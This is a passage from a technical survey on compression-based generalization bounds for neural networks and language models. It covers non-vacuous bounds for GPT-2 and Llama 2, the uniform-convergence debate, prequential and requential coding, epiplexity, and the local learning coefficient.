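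Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied engineers' methods for shrinking networks to a digit classifier with 431,000 weights. They pruned all but 1.5% of the weights and stored the remaining weights with a 4-bit codebook, in a file of 8.1 kilobytes. Because the network tolerated small random changes to its weights, a bits-back argument reduced this to 6.2 kilobytes, which gave an error bound of 46% on the task with all ten digits. They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their pruned network had an effective size of 350 kilobytes and an error bound of 96.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing. Its measured error on held-out photographs was about 40%.

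In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues improved on both results with the random-subspace method from the previous section. The MNIST bound fell to 11.6%, and the bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was 58.2%. On ImageNet they cut the size from 358 kilobytes (the earlier 350, in slightly different units) to 46, but the bound fell only to about 94%. With 1.2 million examples, 46 kilobytes adds about 33 percentage points to the bound, so most of the 94% must be errors on the training photographs. A network that small doesn't fit them well, and a larger network's size would add more to the bound.

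### What language models required

The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and that the loss on each one lies in a fixed range. Neither assumption holds for a language model, whose loss on a token has no upper limit. If the model assigns a token a probability of one in a trillion, the loss on that token is about 40 bits, and a few such tokens could dominate the average.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem with prediction smoothing. They mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

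p(token) = (1 − α)·p_model(token) + α/V

With a vocabulary of about 50,000, smoothing with α = 0.01 limits the loss on any token to 22.3 bits and adds at most 0.015 bits to it. The bound multiplies its square-root term by the width of the loss range. A larger α narrows that range but makes the predictions worse, so the best α is chosen after training and the choice is counted as part of the model's description.

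For the second problem, they treated each document as one independent example and used its average loss per token as its loss. This makes n the number of documents, which is far smaller than the number of tokens, so the code has to be very short. They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in which only a short list of numbers could change. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

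This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the model performed poorly. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for GPT-2 trained in the usual way, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. Compressing the ordinary GPT-2 with only rounding and entropy coding gave a bound of 70.76 bits per token, far worse than guessing.

In their paper on tokens as data points, Lotfi and colleagues count tokens instead of documents. For each position in the training text, they take the difference between the model's loss on the actual next token and its expected loss given everything before that position. The tokens depend on each other, but each difference is zero on average whatever came earlier, so the running total is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits the probability that this total drifts far from zero, much as Hoeffding's does for independent examples.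 The union bound over all networks then works as before, with n equal to the number of tokens.

The gain is large enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models that people actually use:

| Model | Examples are | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, trained in compressed form | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
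| Llama 2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights, 2 bits each | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The Llama bounds use a public text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The smallest Llama model takes up about 14 billion bits and the largest about 140 billion. For a loss range of 15 bits, the formula adds roughly 1 bit per token for the smallest model and 3 for the largest. This difference outweighs the largest model's better predictions.

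These numbers bound the expected loss averaged over contexts that occur in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. They don't bound the loss on new text in general. If the training text contains "The committee met on Tuesday", the bound covers how well the model would have predicted "Thursday" or "Monday" after the same four words, but not how well it predicts sentences that begin differently.

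Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can usually follow a given context, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on fresh tokens by memorising the ones it saw. They also estimated this quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak support, since almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy across a few sizes of one model. Their comparison with Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often it followed the last few, is more convincing. The best bound for such a table was 10.5 bits, using one previous token, because longer contexts made the table too big. GPT-2's bound kept improving with longer contexts, down to 7.6 bits with 1,024 tokens, so it reflects more than word frequencies.

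In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the training text grows along with the model. Training uses a fixed computing budget most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight. At 3 bits per weight, the compressed model takes up about 0.15 bits per training token, regardless of how many weights it has.

In the earlier formula, the penalty grows with the square root of this ratio. Finzi and colleagues prove a sharper inequality whose main term grows with the ratio itself, which is smaller than its square root because the ratio is well below one. The improvement depends on how far the model's loss is from the loss expected under its own predicted probabilities, which can be computed before seeing the next token. In their worked example, the limit on the loss is about 5.5 bits, which is 2.6 bits above the training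 loss of about 2.9. Guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Of the 2.6 bits, 1.8 come from the compressed size, 0.7 from smoothing, and the rest from rounding and the variation in the loss.

They evaluated the bound on models from the Pythia family, which has public training data and checkpoints, and it improved as the models grew. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the two largest terms don't change with model size, so the improvement came from the falling training loss and the two small terms. The bound would improve more if larger models also needed fewer bits per weight, and Finzi and colleagues give theoretical arguments that they do. *Requential Coding* (2026), discussed in the next section, uses a code that describes the training run and reports tighter bounds that also improve with model size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)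 extends such results to training in which a program can check the model's answers.

### What a bound certifies

As *Bound to Disagree* (2026) makes explicit, the theorem covers only networks that the code can describe, which usually excludes the original network. If a compressed classifier has a true error of at most 12% and gives a different answer from the original on 3% of inputs, the original has an error of at most 15%. The 3% is easy to estimate because it requires only fresh inputs, not the right answers. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach for language models. It bounds the loss of a simpler substitute, then adds the measured difference in loss between the substitute and the original. When the compressed network is much worse than the original, as with the ungrammatical GPT-2, this difference is so large that the bound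 is of little use for the original.

The guarantee also holds only for new data from the same source as the training data. A short description of either parity network from the first section would guarantee good performance on new strings of up to 20 digits, but not on the longer strings, where one of the networks often failed.

A non-vacuous bound shows that some network that fits the data has a short description, but a vacuous bound doesn't rule one out. Lotfi and colleagues say that compressibility implies generalization but make no claim about the reverse. Zhou and colleagues prove that a training method that overfits must store a good deal about its particular training examples, so the networks it produces can't all have short descriptions. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels replaced at random. Removing half the weights had almost no effect on any network's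 training accuracy, but as more were removed, accuracy fell faster in the networks trained with more random labels.

A compression bound does not show that a network performs well because it is simple. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 images held out of training, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error is at most 1.2%, however complicated the network is. A compression bound is also a probabilistic guarantee, and it would hold even if the network's short description played no part in how training found it.

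### Do the bounds explain generalization?

The best-known objection comes from Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). Uniform convergence means that the training error is close to the true error for every network in a class at once, and the union bound is one way to prove it. They asked whether uniform convergence can explain good performance on new data even in its strongest form, where the class contains only the networks that training would produce.

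The paper's main counterexample is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A few inputs carry a signal, which has one sign for the first class and the opposite sign for the second. Many more inputs carry only noise. After one step of training, the signal weights are right, but each noise weight is a sum of that input's noise over all the training examples, with the noise from each example multiplied by the sign of its class.

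The signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class on any input. The noise adds about 32 more on a training example, because that example's own noise is part of the sum. On a new input, the noise is unrelated to the sum and adds almost nothing, so the score stays near 4 and the classifier is almost always right.

If the sign of the noise in every training example is reversed, the noise contributes −32, the score drops to −28, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform guarantee has to cover almost all likely samples, including ones that a classifier with nearly no true error gets entirely wrong, so any such guarantee is nearly vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the argument extends to PAC-Bayes bounds, and they found a similar failure in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units.

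Alice can compress this linear classifier by setting all the noise weights to zero, which leaves a classifier with few weights, few errors and a good bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this bound would not fully explain why the original classifier works, and in this example nobody can extend it to the original. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks are also simple on a large scale with many tiny irregularities, and that compression may give good bounds because it removes these irregularities. The noise weights contain nothing about the task, but removing them changes the classifier's answers on the reversed examples, and the bound for the compressed classifier doesn't reveal this.

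Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained network with a substitute that closely imitates it, and split the gap between the true and training errors of the original into three parts:

- the difference in true error between the original and the substitute
- the gap between the substitute's true and training errors
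- the difference in training error between the substitute and the original

Uniform convergence has to handle only the second part. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits from the trained classifier gives a substitute for which uniform convergence works. The technique is therefore still usable, but much of the objection stands, because something else has to account for the other two parts. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence fails for the original predictor in a standard regression problem. This doesn't contradict the classical theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learnability in general, and that uniform convergence may still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one source of data.

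Lotfi and colleagues later criticized some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds, which use part of the training data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. They obtained an error bound of 1.4% on MNIST this way, against 11.6% with a prior that didn't depend on the data. But they found that almost all the learning takes place while choosing the prior, where the bound doesn't apply, and the final step changes very little, so the bound is little more than an ordinary test on held-out data. They argue that a bound can describe the whole learning process only if the prior is fixed before any training.

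Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. A good guarantee therefore requires a prior that already gives enough probability to networks that fit the data. One example has 500 data points and two predictors, one that is always right on the sample and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that gives them equal probability leads to an upper limit of 6.2% on the error. A prior that puts all its probability on a single predictor with 10% error gives a weaker limit of 15.5%, although the average error under that prior is lower.

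In a compression bound, the code serves as the prior. A non-vacuous bound shows that a code fixed in advance gives short codewords to some networks that fit photographs or text well. It doesn't show why the code matches the data, which is a large part of what an explanation of generalization should provide. Kolmogorov complexity has the same limitation because it also depends on the choice of language.

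The bounds are also loose. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes even the best ones for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from held-out data. Finzi and colleagues observe that the gap in performance between training text and new text tends to be extremely small for language models, whereas their bound allows 2.6 bits per token. Zhou and colleagues accept this looseness. They see such bounds as a way to show that a property, in their case compressibility, is relevant to performance, and they don't expect the bounds to predict error accurately.

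The best support for this more modest claim comes from experiments that change the data. In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues compared two networks with 500,000 weights each on CIFAR-10. One was convolutional, which exploits the relationship between neighbouring pixels, and the other was fully connected, which treats all pixels alike. The convolutional network was more compressible and had the lower error bound. After they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the neighbourhoods, it became less compressible and its bound was higher than the fully connected network's. With shuffled labels, both networks had a bound of 100% at every size. Compressibility and performance therefore change together when the structure of the data changes. One would expect this if simplicity causes good performance, but also if structured data produces both.

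The bounds are less reliable for comparing networks of different sizes. Larger language models usually predict new text better than smaller ones trained on the same data. Yet the 2022 bounds for image classifiers were better for networks with fewer weights, and the Llama 2 bounds are best for the 7-billion-weight model and worst for the 70-billion-weight model. The document-level GPT-2 bounds hardly change with size, at 12.12 bits for 124 million weights, 11.96 for 354 million and 12.01 for 849 million. Among the Pythia models, the larger ones were trained on more text and have better bounds. The ranking depends on the code, the amount of data and the inequality that researchers use to calculate the bound.

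## Codes that describe the training run instead of the weights

Suppose a network with a billion weights starts from random values and is trained briefly on ten pages of text. Training changes nearly all the weights a little, and the result is neither sparse nor low-rank. Rounded to 4 bits each, the weights take up four billion bits. But anyone with the random seed, the training procedure and the ten pages can rebuild the network exactly. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, the pages take up about 240,000 bits, and whatever the network learned has to fit into those bits.

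Codecs that store weights use about as many bits for a weight that holds something learned as for one that holds only the noise it started with. The compressed size grows with the number of weights, which is why the largest Llama 2 model had the worst bound. Alice can instead send Bob what he needs to repeat the training.

### Prequential coding

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the 60,000 MNIST images, but only Alice has the labels. They agree on a network layout, its starting weights, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels without any model. Both then train a copy of the network on those labels, and the copies come out identical because everything else is the same. Alice encodes the next batch of labels with the network's predictions. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats:

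L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(label | network trained on all earlier batches)

At the end Bob has the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent any weights. Researchers call this scheme a prequential code, short for "predictive sequential".

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this code with several ways of sending the weights. The table gives the length of the whole message in thousands of bits and the accuracy on held-out images. Figures marked "over" count only the bits for the weights, not those for the labels.

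| Code | MNIST | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels, no model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

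The variational code is the bits-back method with a separate bell curve for each weight, as in Dziugaite and Roy's bounds. The prequential message was about a fifth as long on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training minimises the length of the variational message. The prequential network was also more accurate. Blier and Ollivier suggest that training may have missed the best curves, or that independent bell curves fit the set of good networks badly, but they leave the question open.

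Weight codes have improved since then. The random-subspace network of Lotfi and colleagues takes about 3,000 bits for MNIST, not counting the labels. To recover the network from the 4,100 bits, Bob also needs the 60,000 images.

A prequential code is short when the network learns from few examples. Suppose a network on the addition task guesses at random for the first 2,500 answers and gets every later one right. Alice needs about 17,000 bits to send those 2,500 answers, although the rule can be written in 72. A large network can also do worse than guessing at first, because it overfits the few labels it has. In one of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 runs, the network's predictions beat guessing after 1,000 images, but the whole message became shorter than a plain list of the labels only after 5,000. Switching between models during the transmission reduces the number of these extra bits.

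### Separating the network from the data

The prequential message describes the data and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the bits the final network would need to encode the same data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), this difference is the area between the learning curve and the final loss. The area is zero if the network learns nothing, because the curve is flat, and small if it learns a simple pattern immediately.

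In 2025, Finzi and colleagues calculated the difference for the Pythia language models. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, while the size of a rounded file grows in direct proportion. The rounded file was smaller for every Pythia model, but the fitted curves cross between 20 and 30 billion weights.

The difference is not a compressed size, because no procedure lets Bob recover the network from that many bits. It can also be smaller than the network's shortest description, so it isn't an upper bound either. Suppose the shortest description of the data and network together takes 100 bits, and the shortest description of the data given the network takes 60, which leaves 40 for the network. If both of Alice's codes are longer than necessary, at 110 and 90 bits, the difference is only 20.

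Yang and colleagues found conditions under which the difference is an upper bound on a description length, on average over training sets. The code in their theorem gives short codewords to weights that the training procedure would often produce from the same inputs with other labels. Nobody can write this code down for a real network. The theorem also assumes that the trained network assigns its training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer for them from the weights. This assumption fails when a network fits its labels badly or memorises them so thoroughly that the weights almost identify them. Yang and colleagues can't check it directly. They also derive a generalization bound, but at 95% confidence it multiplies the estimated description length by 40.

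They tested the idea by training 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and comparing the difference with the gap between training loss and loss on held-out images. The correlation was 0.92, against 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights. Some of this agreement follows from how the difference is defined. Alice encodes each batch with a network that hasn't yet trained on it, so the prequential code length is itself a sum of losses on unseen examples. Subtracting the training loss gives something close to that gap.

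The result depends on which final loss one subtracts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss on new examples instead of the training loss. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 labels chosen by coin toss. Encoding them during training takes at least 1,000 bits. The final training loss is zero, so subtracting it leaves at least 1,000 bits, which estimates how much the network stores. On new examples the network can't do better than one bit per label. If it guesses there, subtracting that loss leaves about zero, which estimates how much of what it stores carries over to new data.

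### Why the randomness of the data matters

For language models, the prequential code has a more serious weakness. Bob doesn't have the training text, so Alice has to send all of it, including everything that no model could predict. A perfect model might know that committees meet on Tuesday or Friday with equal probability, but it still needs one bit to record which day this committee met. Qiu and colleagues split the expected length into two sums over training steps:

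E[L_preq] = Σ H(X_t) + Σ KL(P* ‖ P_t)

Here H(X_t) is the entropy of batch t, its unavoidable randomness. P* is the true source of the text, and P_t is the network after t steps. The first sum keeps growing after the network has stopped learning. The second is also larger than necessary, because at every step Alice sends enough information to cover the whole gap between the network's predictions and P*, while the network learns only a little from each batch.

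For a network with 100 million weights trained on two billion tokens, the prequential message was longer than the uncompressed file of 32-bit weights.

### How requential coding works

*Requential Coding* (Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) relies on the fact that Bob doesn't need Alice's actual training text, because a different text from the same source would train the network about as well. Bob's network can therefore write its own training text, and Alice only has to send enough information to steer it.

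The network that they want to describe is the student. Alice and Bob agree on its layout, its starting weights, the training procedure and a random seed. Alice also has a teacher, usually a second network with the same layout that trains on real text. At each step:

1. Alice and Bob use the shared seed to define a numbered list of candidate batches, all sampled from the student's current predictions.
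2. Alice compares how probable each candidate is under the teacher and under the student. She accepts one by a rule which ensures that the accepted batch has the same distribution as a sample from the teacher.
3. She sends its number.
4. Bob regenerates that batch from the seed and the number.
5. Both train the student on it, so their copies stay identical. Alice's teacher then trains on more real text.

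Bob never needs the teacher. He generates only the accepted candidates, so decoding takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

Suppose a batch consists of 1,000 separate sentences that begin "The committee met on", and the student gives "Tuesday" and "Friday" a probability of one half each. Encoding the 1,000 next words with the student's predictions takes one bit per word, or 1,000 bits in total, whichever day each sentence has. The table splits these bits into the part due to randomness in the teacher's own predictions and the part due to the divergence between teacher and student.

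| Teacher's probabilities (Tuesday / Friday) | Naming the exact words | Random even for the teacher | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| 75% / 25% | 1,000 bits | 811 bits | 189 bits |
| 99% / 1% | 1,000 bits | 81 bits | 919 bits |

With requential coding, Alice spends only the last column, plus a small overhead. In the first row the teacher agrees with the student, so the first candidate will always do and its number takes hardly any bits. In the second row, the simplest rule for a single word is to accept every "Tuesday" and one "Friday" in three. Of twelve candidates, about six are "Tuesday" and six "Friday", so she would accept six and two, which are the teacher's proportions. For whole batches this rule wastes bits (about 585 instead of 189), but more elaborate rules come close to the divergence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected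 total is at most

Σ [KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)) + 5.21]

where Q_t is the teacher and P_t the student at step t. In the second row of the table, the extra terms add 20 bits.

Alice would have to search roughly 2¹⁸⁹ candidates, which is impossible. She could split the batch into twenty blocks of 50 sentences and search about 700 candidates for each, but the overhead would then add 240 bits to the 189. Qiu and colleagues measure compressed size without sending a message. They sample each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting size is valid because a generalization bound requires only that the code exists. The actual message could be longer than the calculated average, but for a 100-million-weight model they estimate the deviation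 at under 1%, with 99% probability.

The total message length depends on the teacher, which should be only slightly ahead of the student. To shorten the message, Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real text until it is as good as it was before the reset. This adds no bits to the message because the student isn't updated in the meantime, and the new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's.

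### Measured sizes and the resulting bound

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on two billion tokens each of web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small greyscale images sent pixel by pixel. Describing the training run took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The total was smaller than a 4-bit file of the same weights for all three kinds of data, and much smaller for the characters and images. The area above the final loss, which isn't a valid code, gave larger sizes than the prequential code, which is valid.

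For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per training token, compared with 0.2 for a file with 4-bit weights. In the sharper bound from the previous section, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the term that depends on compressed size would be about 0.5 bits per token instead of 2.2.

The requential bound was computed for models with up to a billion weights and compared with the bound from an idealised 4-bit file. The file is assumed to keep the original model's loss after rounding, so a real 4-bit file would do worse. The requential bound was still lower when the amount of data grew with the model, and it improved with model size. For a character-level model of web text with 247 million weights, it allows a gap of 0.26 nats (0.38 bits) per character between training loss and expected loss. The earlier token-level bounds cover the same quantity.

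The code also accounts reasonably well for overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the message grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was best after about one pass through the data. A file of rounded weights would have stayed the same size throughout.

### The ranking of small and large models reverses

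Qiu and colleagues then compared how many bits models of different sizes need to reach the final loss of the smallest model. Among models trained on characters and images, which had from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the larger the model, the fewer bits it needed. Among models trained on ordinary tokens, which had up to a billion weights, the larger ones also needed fewer bits than the smaller ones.

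Ensembles gave the same result. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four and eight models with 77 million weights each, and averaged their predictions. The models in an ensemble all train on the same accepted batches, so Alice sends one list of numbers regardless of the ensemble's size. The ensemble of eight has more than 600 million weights, yet it reached the same loss as the single model with fewer bits.

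Rounded weights give the opposite order. At 4 bits per weight, eight models take up eight times as much space as one, and a model with 247 million weights takes up about 145 times as much as one with 1.7 million. So the larger model is more complex when measured by its rounded weights, but simpler at equal loss when measured by the requential code. Larger models that train on proportionally more text do need more bits in total under the requential code, but the total grows more slowly than the number of weights.

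Both codes give only upper bounds on the length of a network's shortest description, so we can't tell from either ranking which network's shortest description is shorter. Larger networks learn a lot from each batch, which makes their requential messages short. Bob also does more computation to decode a larger model, which Qiu and colleagues think accounts for part of the advantage. They expect that small models could be compressed further by using a larger model to encode their training batches, which could shrink the difference or even reverse it again. A ranking by compressed size can therefore depend more on the codec than on the networks, even when the sizes differ by a lot.

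### Learnable information in data

A code that ignores randomness can also measure how much a dataset has to teach. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a quantity for this, which they call epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data, take the one that minimises

program length + expected bits for the data given the program

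The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are the randomness that an observer with this much computing time can't remove. In the terms of the first section, epiplexity is the model part of the best two-part code under a time limit. It is small for coin tosses, because no model helps, and for endless repetition, because a tiny model is enough.

How much there is to learn from data depends on the time limit. A short program can produce the output of a pseudorandom generator, just as one can produce the digits of π. But nearly all of that output is random to an observer with too little time to find the generator's seed, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it.

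Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi, Qiu and colleagues train networks and estimate the program length with the requential code or, with less computation, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. The area is typically several times larger, but the two estimates rank datasets similarly. Text had more learnable information than chess games, which had more than small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. When Qiu and colleagues used the prequential code without subtraction, random strings, images and text all had similar sizes.

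One of their experiments gives a reason for caution about estimated sizes. They trained networks to predict the result of running a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which a very short rule sets each cell from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Networks that predicted the final row directly seemed to need longer descriptions as the computing budget grew, because they learned more of the patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows one by one did better. The estimated description length then fell abruptly, probably because the network had learned the short rule. Before that point, the estimate was the size of an approximation to the rule, and nobody could have told from it that a much simpler solution existed.

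### What the requential code cannot measure

The code describes the student, which has trained only on text that it generated and the teacher selected. Compressing an existing network this way means distilling it into a student and then measuring how far their predictions differ. The result is a lossy compression of the original, as with pruning and rounding. The method also requires a full training run, so the compute it needs rises with the size of the model, whereas anyone can round the weights of a released model in a few hours.

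The code also never shrinks, because every training step adds bits and nothing removes them when the student later forgets what it learned. If a student learned French and then lost it during long training on English, the code would still contain the selections that taught it French. Similarly, if a network first memorised a table of sums and later replaced the table with the rule for addition, its weights might then have a much shorter description, but the requential code would still include the bits for the table. Qiu and colleagues regard removing the forgotten information from the code as an open problem.

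## Loss-landscape volume and how coarsely weights can be rounded

The prequential code requires training a new network. For a finished network, it takes less compute to measure how far the weights can move before the predictions get worse.

Take a network with a single weight somewhere between 0 and 1. If every value from 0.3 to 0.4 works equally well, Alice can send one decimal digit. If only the values between 0.34160 and 0.34161 work, she has to send five. In bits, naming an interval that covers a fraction f of the range takes log₂(1/f), which is 3.3 bits for the wide interval and 16.6 for the narrow one. With many weights, volume takes the place of length:

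code length = −log₂(V(ε) / V)

Here V is the volume of all the weight settings that Alice and Bob allow, and V(ε) is the volume of the part where the loss is within ε of the trained network's loss.

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, give a simple argument that this is a real code length. Alice and Bob use a shared seed to draw the same random weight settings, and Alice sends the number of the first draw that works. Bob then has a network that works, though not necessarily Alice's own. If one setting in a million works, the number takes about 20 bits, and the chance that it takes over ten bits more is below one in a thousand. Alice could never finish this search for a real network, but as with the prequential code, that doesn't matter for a generalization bound.

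The same volume fraction f can be used directly in PAC-Bayes bounds. If P is the distribution that Alice and Bob draw from, and Q is P restricted to the settings that work, the KL divergence from P to Q is exactly log₂(1/f) bits. For settings that fit all n training examples, Bernstein and Yue use a bound of (ln(1/f) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1) on the average error on new data. With 10,000 examples, log₂(1/f) = 1,000 bits and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is about 7%.

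The idea is older than modern deep learning. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced the bits-back argument for neural networks to keep the description of the weights short during training. According to Blier and Ollivier, this compression viewpoint motivated variational methods, including the variational code that did poorly in their comparison. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber called a large region of weight settings with similarly small error a "flat minimum", and measured the network's complexity by the number of bits needed to locate this region.

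### How the volume shrinks with the tolerance

The code length depends on the tolerance ε, so an arbitrary choice of ε gives an arbitrary code length. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore look at how fast the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as ε does. The table shows how much this rate can vary, using three losses with two weights each. It gives the number of bits needed to specify the low-loss region within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

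| Loss | Shape of the low-loss region | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a small disc | 13.6 | 26.9 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | a diagonal strip | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | a cross with flared arms | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1/4 |

In the first case, the data determine both weights. In the second, they determine only the sum, so Alice can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing the loss. In the third, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and it rises very slowly as w₂ moves away from zero.

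The last column is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Close to a minimum, and apart from a logarithmic factor that some losses add, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

so halving the tolerance costs about λ extra bits. From 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ there are 13.3 halvings, which cost 13.3 bits in the first row and about a quarter of that in the third. If the data pin down all d weights of a network and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2. Directions that make no difference contribute nothing, and directions in which the loss rises only as the fourth power contribute a quarter instead of a half. The law comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

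Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that rescaling layers can change the measured volume without changing the function. The coefficient λ has a clear advantage over the volume, because Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of variables alters it.

### From the coefficient to bits per weight

Suppose Alice sends n examples with a two-part code. If she sends the weights with tolerance ε, each example takes up to ε more bits than it would with the best weights. At ε = 1/n the extra length over all the examples is about one bit, so greater precision would save almost nothing, and less precision would lengthen the data part. Specifying the weights to a tolerance of 1/n takes about λ·log₂ n bits. A theorem shows that some two-part code is longer than a code based on the true source of the data by λ log n, plus terms that grow more slowly.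 For a million examples, λ·log₂ n is about 20, 10 and 5 bits for the three losses in the table.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source exactly, and that no outcome has a probability close to zero. Text violates the first assumption, which the bounds for language models also made.

The network with the shortest total length, n times the loss plus λ log n, can change as the number of examples n grows. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 1,000. The simpler network gives the shorter message up to about 1.4 million examples, and the more accurate one does after that.

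Ordinary rounding brings in a further approximation. If Alice rounds d weights to a grid with spacing h, each grid point stands for a small cube of volume h^d. Setting this volume equal to V(ε) gives the number of bits per weight:

b = (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

For a fixed tolerance, the bits per weight should therefore grow linearly with λ. But the formula compares only volumes, and a cube with the right volume can still stick out of the low-loss region. Rounding is certain to keep the loss within the tolerance only if the whole cube lies inside that region.

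For the diagonal strip, the formula gives too few bits for plain rounding. Let ε be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and let each weight range over an interval of length 1. The formula then gives 5 bits per weight. Rounding to 5 bits can change each weight by 1/64 and their sum by 1/32, which raises the loss to 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousand times the tolerance. A uniform grid that guarantees the tolerance needs 10 bits per weight, or 20 in total. Alice can reach the 10 bits in total that the volume allows by sending only w₂. Bob sets w₁ to zero, and Alice chooses w₂ to give the right sum. To do this, she has to know which combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss. Plain rounding doesn't use this freedom, but GPTQ uses some of it by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error.

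### Rounding the Pythia models

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a trained language model, so Lau and colleagues estimate it with a random walk. The walk starts at the trained weights. At each step it moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards where they started. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

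where β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. In a wide valley the walk can wander without raising the loss much, which gives a small estimate.

The method gives accurate values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks only multiply matrices together, and their true coefficients are known. In a later benchmark on such networks, *From Global to Local* (2025), versions of the walk that adapt their step size to each weight were the least sensitive to the choice of step size. Ordinary networks have no known true value to compare with, so Lau and colleagues instead trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, all of which tend to improve performance on new data. The estimates fell and accuracy on held-out images rose.

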